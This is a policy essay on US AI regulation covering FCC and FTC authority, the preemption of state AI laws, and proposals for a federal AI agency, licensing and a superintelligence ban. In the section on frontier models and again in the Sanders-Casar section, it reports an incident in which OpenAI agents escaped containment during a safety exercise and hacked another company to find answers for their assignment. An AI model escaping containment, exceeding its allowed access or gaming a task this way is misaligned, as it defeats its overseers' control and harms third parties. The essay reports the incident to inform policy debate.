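In July 2024 the FCC voted three to two, along party lines, to seek comments on a proposed rule about AI in political advertising. As the law firm Pillsbury describes it, radio and television stations would have had to ask every buyer of political airtime whether an advertisement contained AI-generated content. If it did, the station would have had to say so on air and in its public file on political advertising. Cable and satellite television operators would also have had to show a disclaimer, according to the Free State Foundation's *Webinar Panel Weighs FCC's Proposed AI Political Ad Regulation* (2024). The rule would have covered advertisements about issues as well as candidates. It would not have banned any advertisements or applied to the internet.

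ABC News' *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads* reports that Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, argued that "the public has a right to know" if a campaign had used AI to make an advertisement. No statute explicitly gave the public that right, and the FCC relied on general provisions of the Communications Act that let it make rules in the "public interest".

Courts have read those words broadly since the 1940s, because broadcasters hold licences to use public airwaves. But Congress has also passed specific rules that require stations to identify who paid for political advertisements and to keep the political file. A court could decide that the FCC may not add to those rules. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down an FCC rule that made television stations describe on-screen action for blind viewers, ruling that the agency's general powers did not cover programme content.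 An AI label would burden stations less than describing the action, but it also concerns content.

On 7 October 2024, the Federalist Society, not RTP, held an online forum on the proposal. The Federalist Society's *The FCC's Proposal to Regulate Political Ads Using Artificial Intelligence* lists three speakers: Brendan Carr, then the FCC's senior Republican; Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission (FEC); and Chris Lewis, president of Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet. Randolph May of the Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank, moderated.

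According to Neenan (2024), in *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election*, Carr argued that the only disclosure the FCC could require in political advertisements was the existing one, of who had paid for them. He told the forum that *Loper Bright* and the Constitution left the regulation of political speech to "the people's elected representatives in Congress". He also objected to a footnote in the proposal that held broadcasters responsible for misleading advertisements. He said it revived 1960s policies that the FCC had largely abandoned, and could make the agency "the speech police".

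Smith thought the matter belonged to the FEC, whose even split between the parties makes it hard for either to act alone. According to Communications Daily's *Carr and Former FEC Chair Question FCC Authority on AI Political Ads*, he compared the FCC's plan to having the Federal Reserve regulate political advertisements on the grounds that campaigns buy them with money. The comparison goes too far, because the FCC has enforced some rules on political advertising for decades, while the Federal Reserve has none.

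Lewis emphasised that history, describing the proposal as an update to existing disclosure rules that would complement the FEC's work. He said it dealt only with "the limited scope of broadcast" and threatened nobody's licence. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, also supported the rule in 2024. In the supporters' view, if the FCC can require stations, in the public interest, to name an advertisement's sponsor, it can also require them to disclose that a candidate's voice is synthetic.

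The Free State Foundation had filed an objection with the FCC based on the major questions doctrine. It argued that rules on election speech have great political significance, so the FCC would need clear authorisation from Congress, which the words "public interest" do not provide. The proposal was a weak candidate for the doctrine because its cost was modest and it resembled duties that stations already had. The FCC would have had more trouble answering the simpler objection that Congress had dealt with political advertising in detail and never mentioned how advertisers make their advertisements.

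No court had to decide the question. Carr correctly predicted that the FCC would run out of time before the November election, and President Trump made him chairman in January 2025. Carr did not oppose every AI rule. In August 2024 he had voted for a proposal to help people identify AI-generated calls and texts, according to RCR Wireless News' *FCC proposes rules for AI-generated robocalls, texts*. That proposal relied on the robocall law, which gave the FCC much more specific wording to work with.

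### The campaign against state AI laws

Under Carr, the FCC has considered using its powers to preempt, or override, state AI laws. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its work under the Communications Act. That September, the FCC sought public comment on the question in two proceedings about building telephone and wireless networks. It asked whether state limits on AI were "effectively prohibiting" telecommunications services and invited commenters to "provide legal theories" for its authority to preempt those limits, according to Regulatory Oversight, a law-firm blog.

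In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order also directed the FCC to open a proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, and the FTC to explain how its own statute might displace some state laws.

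Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, told Vermont legislators that an executive order cannot directly preempt a state law, but a federal regulation can. The plan therefore depended on what Congress had authorised the two agencies to do. Carr told a Senate committee on 17 December that the FCC would start a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes". Gomez said at the same hearing that the FCC had "very dubious authority" because the Communications Act did not mention AI or give the agency this power (FedScoop, *Brendan Carr says FCC will be 'open-minded' on Trump order*, 2025).

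### TechFreedom's argument

The fullest case against the FCC's power to preempt state AI laws comes from TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank that wants Congress to preempt them "as quickly as possible". *Comments of TechFreedom* (Dunstan, Szóka and Jung, 2025) begins with a 1986 Supreme Court decision that an agency can preempt state law only when it acts within the authority Congress gave it. Congress gave the FCC authority over communication by wire and radio. But the usual federal definition of AI describes a machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and such a machine can run inside a single data centre without sending anything to anyone.

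The FCC has long declined to regulate companies, such as Netflix, merely because they send content over the internet. Many AI services also travel over networks, and Dunstan and colleagues compare regulating them for that reason to the Department of Transportation regulating farms because lorries carry produce on the highways.

The FCC also has what courts call ancillary authority, which lets it regulate matters outside its express powers when it must do so to carry out a duty Congress gave it. Dunstan and colleagues stress that courts read this authority narrowly. In 2005 an appeals court rejected FCC rules meant to stop people copying television broadcasts, because the rules were "ancillary to nothing". In 2010 the same court held that a general statement of policy by Congress was not enough to support ancillary authority.

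Carr had pointed to Section 253 of the Communications Act, which bars state laws that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any company from providing a telecommunications service. The act defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". A chatbot produces new content in reply to what the user sends, so it does not fit the definition.

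The best reply is that Section 253 concerns how a state law affects companies that provide telecommunications services, whether or not AI is such a service itself. Suppose a telephone company uses AI to route traffic, and a state requires human review of such automated decisions. If the company could no longer run its network as a result, the FCC could invoke Section 253 without claiming any power over AI in general. The FCC framed its 2025 questions this way, and INCOMPAS, a trade association, called the proposed preemption "targeted", according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*.

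Dunstan and colleagues do not fully answer this argument, but they show that it would achieve little. Courts require proof that a state law materially inhibits service, and a higher cost is not always enough. Section 253 also allows even-handed state rules that protect consumers. In December 2025, 23 state attorneys general described their AI laws to the FCC, including laws on rent-setting software and consumer scams. They argued that none was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*. And a power to remove particular obstacles to telephone service would not support a national disclosure standard for AI developers, which the president asked the FCC to consider in the executive order.

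### The FTC's theory

The FTC has gone further than the FCC. On 1 July 2026 it voted two to zero to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about accuracy in AI. The FTC reasons that AI companies have led users to expect systems that try to answer accurately, so a company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal may deceive them, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids. Obeying a state law would not be a defence. The FTC gives Colorado's AI Act as an example of a law that appears to make companies alter their models' output, and argues that federal law implicitly preempts such a law where the two conflict.

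The argument is weakest in its reliance on the word "secretly". A developer that adjusts a hiring model to reduce the risk of discrimination under Colorado law, and tells its customers so, can obey both that law and the federal ban on deception. The FTC accepts that truthful and prominent disclosure can avoid liability. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests the FTC might answer that a state law can also be invalid if it obstructs the purpose of a federal law, for instance by pressing developers into changes they cannot easily explain. That argument stretches a ban on deception a long way. A policy statement also lacks the force of a regulation, so the theory would displace a state law only if a court accepted the FTC's reading of Section 5.

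No court had done so by late November 2026. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over Colorado's original law, but in May, before any ruling, the state replaced it with a milder one based on notice to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), published on 29 November, still describes the FTC's statement as proposed. It covers the year's federal preemption efforts but mentions no FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard.

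Attention has moved to Congress, where the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, now wants stricter state laws to survive. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still arguing over preemption at a conference in early December.

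### The 2024 objections applied to preemption

Carr argued in 2024 that the FCC could not base a new duty on general language when Congress had not addressed the subject. His argument is stronger against a national standard for AI models than it was against the advertising rule. That rule applied to stations the FCC licenses and added to disclosures they already made. An AI standard would apply to developers over whom the FCC has never had authority, and it would override many states' laws. Smith's joke about the Federal Reserve, which is close to TechFreedom's about farms, fits an AI standard better than it fit its original target.

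The major questions doctrine also weighs against FCC preemption of state AI laws. The stakes are larger, the claimed power is newer, and the Supreme Court has counted Congress's refusal to pass a similar measure as a reason for doubt. The Senate's 99-to-1 vote does not settle what the Communications Act means, but it would make it hard for the FCC to argue that Congress had quietly granted the power decades earlier. Only a narrow use of Section 253 avoids most of these objections, because Congress expressly provided for preemption in that section.

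Carr could answer that his complaint in 2024 was partly about political speech, which needs special protection, and that opening a proceeding doesn't commit the FCC to anything. His critics have changed sides too, since EPIC and Public Knowledge both supported the FCC's authority over political advertisements and now deny its authority over state AI laws. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge wrote that the question of state laws "isn't even a close call", according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). Their positions are easier to reconcile than Carr's, because the FCC has jurisdiction over broadcasters but usually not over AI developers.

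Carr, who has spoken at Federalist Society events, suggested as FCC chairman that Section 253 might support FCC preemption of state AI laws. Two RTP contributors, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, have instead discussed preemption by Congress. Writing for the R Street Institute in June 2025, they described the proposed moratorium on state laws as an act of express preemption. In April 2026 Frazier debated Charlie Bullock at a Stanford Federalist Society event on whether Congress should preempt the states, according to Stanford Law School's *Pillar 2* (2026).

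## Proposals for a new federal AI agency or licence

At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked senators to create an agency that would license AI development "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke a developer's licence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, quotes the testimony. Altman also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, including one for whether a model can copy itself, and outside experts to audit the results. Several committee members welcomed the idea of an agency, and Dick Durbin called it "historic" that companies were asking for regulation. IBM, which also testified, preferred what it called precision regulation, carried out by existing agencies under existing laws.

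RTP responded the same month with a podcast, *Tech Roundup Episode 18*. In it, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer discussed options ranging from voluntary transparency to licensing and a global regulator, and asked whether regulators already had the tools they needed. They gave a fuller answer in a 2023 essay, "The Problem with AI Licensing & an 'FDA for Algorithms'", published on the Federalist Society's blog rather than through RTP.

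### Chilson and Thierer's case against an agency

The essay on the Federalist Society's blog starts from the usual reason for creating an agency, specialisation. Congress gains nothing by delegating a problem if the knowledge needed to solve it is easy to obtain, and little by giving one agency unrelated problems that need different kinds of knowledge. Supporters of an AI agency must therefore identify a need for expertise that no existing body meets.

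Chilson and Thierer accept that different uses of AI share a core of technical knowledge, but argue that deciding whether to regulate a use depends mostly on understanding that use. The risks of AI in policing have little in common with its risks in music or gaming, and the people who understand each field already work in dozens of agencies. Federal regulators of road vehicles, medicines and consumer products can also recall unsafe products, including those that contain software.

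They conclude from this that an agency with power over every use of AI would regulate the whole economy. They call it "a shadow legislator" that would replace Congress and parts of many other agencies. The United States has never had a general regulator for software, computers or consumer electronics. They also predict regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates. Companies that help write the first rules could raise their rivals' costs, and developers of open-source models would probably suffer.

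Chilson and Thierer propose that officials study each use of AI and ask whether competition, reputation and industry codes already control its risks. If serious gaps remained, policymakers would first strengthen the agency with expertise in that industry.

This reasoning works well for hiring software or medical devices, but the objections about power and capture don't apply equally to every kind of agency. A regulator of all AI would have enormous power, but so many industries with conflicting interests would lobby it that no single industry could easily control it. The narrower kind that Altman had proposed, which would regulate a few leading developers, would be easier to capture but would not be legislating for the whole economy.

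### Frontier models and the comparison with drugs

The phrase "FDA for algorithms" refers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, developed the comparison in "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017). He compares complex drugs to "black-box" algorithms, whose workings outsiders cannot easily inspect, and argues that dangerous algorithms could cause crises like those that shaped the FDA. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell write that "not every piece of code needs tight oversight" and propose conditions that would trigger a review, which avoids much of the overreach that Chilson and Thierer fear.

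The AI Now Institute finds the model attractive mainly because it makes companies responsible for testing a product before the public uses it. It also warns that approval could become "check-box certification" and draw attention away from the enforcement powers that agencies already have. In discussing which systems to cover, it agrees with Chilson and Thierer that the risks of AI depend closely on where people use it.

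Some risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, arise before anyone has chosen a use for the model. A model might escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find answers for their assignment. Computer-crime law allows prosecutors to act after such an event, but it does not give them the skills or the mandate to check a laboratory's containment beforehand.

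Frontier testing is therefore a good candidate for the unmet need that Chilson and Thierer's test requires. Their preferred remedy, strengthening the agency that knows the relevant industry, helps little before a model has entered any industry. But the need for expertise does not prove that a separate agency is necessary. Laura Stanley, then a law clerk, suggested at a June 2023 Federalist Society webinar that existing agencies could regulate particular applications while an office inside one of them handled the most serious risks.

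An expert body can also be useful without a licensing power. In a June 2026 proposal, OpenAI favoured a government evaluator that could not block a model's release. Eight days later, Anthropic, another AI developer, proposed a system that resembled aviation safety regulation and would let the government block or reverse releases that failed its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts the two plans and notes that most of what OpenAI's plan would need to function does not yet exist.

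The AI Now Institute's account of the FDA gives some support to Chilson and Thierer's warning about regulatory capture. By one 2022 estimate, fees from companies seeking approval fund 65 per cent of the FDA's work. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation. An AI regulator would have an additional problem, because its auditors would probably need to rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose AI products the regulator would oversee.

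The FDA is one of the agencies on which Chilson and Thierer would rely, so these facts do not clearly favour leaving AI to existing agencies. They do suggest that Congress should fund a new regulator directly and limit the movement of staff between it and the companies. Limiting that movement would make it harder to hire the people best able to test frontier models, who often work for the developers.

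### Which systems and which risks

The Society's Administrative Law practice group hosted the June webinar, which Aram Gavoor moderated. According to the Federalist Society's *New Voices in Administrative Law* (2023), Seanhenry VanDyke, a law clerk at a federal appeals court, began by asking which systems an agency would cover. Altman had proposed a capability threshold, but VanDyke said nobody at the hearing seemed to know where to set it. If Congress left the threshold vague, an agency created because of ChatGPT might end up regulating search engines, maps and smart-home devices.

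VanDyke spoke a year before *Loper Bright* and relied partly on *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), which required courts to defer to agencies even on the limits of the agencies' own jurisdiction. Courts no longer owe that deference, so an agency would find it harder to expand its reach by reinterpreting its statute. VanDyke also cited as a warning the decades of litigation over which "waters of the United States" the Clean Water Act covers. A vague definition of AI could produce the same kind of dispute, and that risk is now more serious.

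A numerical threshold would be clearer, but it would go out of date. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, which the AI Now Institute described as just above the level of any model then in use. Anthropic's 2026 framework would begin with computing thresholds, review them at least once a year and eventually replace them with measures of capability. The reason, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, is that the computing power needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall. Regular revision would keep the threshold current, but whoever revises it would also decide which companies the law covers, so Congress would itself need to set the criteria for revision.

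VanDyke's second question was how Congress could prepare for dangers it cannot foresee. If a statute lets an agency act against election interference and algorithmic discrimination, and AI later creates a different grave danger, a court could treat that danger as a major question that Congress never assigned to the agency. If Congress instead tells the agency to address whatever serious risks emerge, challengers could argue that Congress has delegated its lawmaking power without adequate guidance. VanDyke called this a "catch 22", though he tied the delegation problem to a stricter nondelegation doctrine that Justice Neil Gorsuch had proposed and the Supreme Court had not adopted.

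The dilemma is less severe than it appeared in 2023. The Court declined to adopt a stricter rule on delegation in 2025, and the major questions doctrine requires Congress to grant a power clearly, but not to list every event that might call for it. For example, Congress could authorise an agency to stop the release of a model that it finds likely to cause mass deaths, and specify the evidence the agency needs. That law would define the power and the harm but leave the cause open. The AI Now Institute suggests going further and expressly letting the agency resolve ambiguities and "any major questions" in its statute. A clause that broad would invite the delegation challenge that VanDyke described, as the institute partly acknowledges.

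VanDyke suggested keeping the expertise inside Congress, in a permanent committee with specialist staff. He noted that when Congress legislated for internet platforms in 1996, it concentrated on child sexual exploitation and then showed little will to revisit the law as fraud and privacy problems grew. A committee could notice new dangers sooner, but Congress would still have to pass a law each time, which is usually the slowest step.

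### Presidential control after Trump v. Slaughter

At the webinar, Stanley mainly discussed how independent an AI agency should be of the president. She favoured an agency whose leaders the president could easily dismiss. Such an agency would have to send its rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations. At the time, OIRA did not review the rules of independent agencies. OIRA makes agencies justify rules by their costs and benefits, consults other departments and looks for duplication. Stanley thought this review would make it harder for an agency to do favours for established companies. She also worried that an independent agency could contradict the Justice Department in court.

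Congress no longer has much choice on either matter. In February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which requires independent agencies to submit their significant rules to OIRA and to follow the legal interpretations of the president and attorney general. A later president could revoke that order, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which ended the FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal, is harder to undo because it rests on the Constitution.

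The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court treated issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing private parties as executive power, and that the president must be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it. Licensing AI developers would almost certainly count as executive power too. VanDyke predicted in 2023 that if the Court moved in this direction, an agency that licensed or audited AI would need a head the president could remove at will. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

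Chief Justice Roberts left Congress free to create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. This supports VanDyke's idea of expert staff for Congress, but such a body could only advise on licences, not issue them. The Congressional Research Service lists other ways to restrain a president, such as requiring Senate approval of an agency's leaders or a supermajority vote before a commission can act. Those rules would slow the agency down, which would be a serious drawback if it had only weeks to examine a model.

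Stanley's safeguard, OIRA review, also has a gap, because OIRA reviews general rules and a licensing agency's most valuable decisions would concern individual companies. After *Slaughter*, a president could dismiss an official for refusing to approve a political ally's model or to block a critic's. Stanley cited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that closeness to the president can shield an agency from interest groups, but that protection fails when the president shares their aims. A licensing law would therefore need to require published reasons for each decision and a quick appeal to a court.

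### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most far-reaching proposal on 3 September 2026. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The pause would last until the department had rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison.

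*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if developers could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. VanDyke's question about coverage applies most strongly to the first definition. It does not specify which humans set the standard or how many tasks make a broad range, and a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet it. Courts can strike down criminal laws that do not give fair notice of what they forbid, so a crime carrying a 20-year sentence would need a more exact test.

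The bill does better on VanDyke's dilemma because Congress would decide the main question, whether anyone may build superintelligence, and the department would enforce that decision. A cabinet department also fits *Slaughter*, since presidents have always been able to dismiss cabinet secretaries. But a president opposed to regulation could use that control to end the pause quickly by having the department issue weak rules, and one who delayed setting up the department could prolong the pause indefinitely.

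Sanders and Casar's main evidence of urgency is the loss of control over AI agents. They say in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' breach. That delay is a good reason for outside monitoring but a less direct reason to stop all advanced development. Chilson and Thierer's fear of regulatory capture is a weaker objection to a pause than to a licence, because a pause would stop the leading laboratories first. A pause could still protect those companies' existing products from new competitors.

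### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and control of the overall pace of development. Under the plan, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

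A licensing regime makes developers wait for approval, so an understaffed agency stops work by being slow. If the government instead has a power to block, developers may proceed unless it objects, and dangerous models get through when the agency has too few staff. Amodei's fixed waiting period falls between the two because it gives evaluators time without making every project depend on a decision.

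David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", an accusation similar to Chilson and Thierer's warning about companies that help write the first rules. Karpf, who is more favourable to regulation, reached a related conclusion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself.

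Anthropic plainly has an interest in the rules, but they may not favour it. A waiting period hurts the company with the strongest model most, since that company gains most from using it immediately. Parekh (2026), a technology commentator, notes that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, far shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. The legal version would burden Anthropic more than its voluntary policy does. Testing and auditing requirements, however, favour rich companies, which can absorb fixed costs that might ruin smaller ones. Whether the plan protects incumbents depends largely on where Congress sets the threshold for coverage.

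Anthropic's June framework has some protection against capture. Developers would have to hire evaluators with no financial ties to them, and a system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from choosing the most lenient ones. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". The framework's safeguards protect the evaluators better than they protect the agency, whose leaders would still answer to the president.

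Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, although leaders of other large AI companies called for rules on the same day. The proposals may fare better in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to resist any bill, and a president can veto it.

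### What a new statute would settle

No agency could create any of these schemes by reinterpreting an old law. The FDA can require approval for an AI medical device because Congress made approval a condition of selling certain devices, but the FTC Act does not require anyone to get the FTC's permission before training a model. If the FTC based a general AI licence on that act, a court would almost certainly treat it as a major question, and the FTC would probably lose even on an ordinary reading of the act.

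An executive order can direct federal agencies and set conditions for government contracts, but it needs a statute behind it to impose a general duty on private developers. Only Congress can create the prison sentences in the Sanders and Casar bill. Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report to the government. It did not require them to obtain approval, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026 Amodei argued that Trump's AI order should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

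A clear statute would resolve most of the major questions objection. *Loper Bright* would still matter in marginal disputes, such as whether a modified open-source model counts as a new one. A nondelegation challenge would still be possible, but weak under current precedent if Congress stated the harm and the criteria.

A law creating an AI agency or licence could not override the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Chilson and Thierer argue that if computer code is speech, algorithms are too, and that compulsory audits could let politicians meddle with platforms that carry speech. The AI Now Institute, which is much more supportive of regulation, also expects constitutional challenges to rules about what models may produce. A test of whether a model can help to build a weapon would be easier to defend in court than a judgement about the model's accuracy or political balance.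 A court might treat a refusal to let a developer publish a model's code and weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as a restraint on publication, which would make the refusal harder to defend.

The practical objections would also remain. Chilson and Thierer say auditing an algorithm is "inherently subjective" because the auditor must rank values such as privacy, safety and accuracy. Auditing for fairness is more subjective than testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer, but someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable. Stanley raised the possibility of evasion, saying that Italian programmers' output fell by half for two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, then recovered as they bypassed the ban. Governments can supervise a few companies with huge data centres more easily than millions of users, though supervision would become harder if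 dangerous models became cheap to train.

Speakers at the webinar also disagreed about the risks of delaying regulation. Eli Nachmany worried that foreign rivals would exploit AI whatever the United States did, and Stanley doubted that anyone could predict the technology's effects. VanDyke compared AI with the industries that Congress tried to clean up in the 1970s, when regulators had to impose new pollution standards on industries that had operated for decades. If that comparison holds, Chilson and Thierer's long study of each application could make later regulation harder, because companies would by then have built their products and data centres without any rules.
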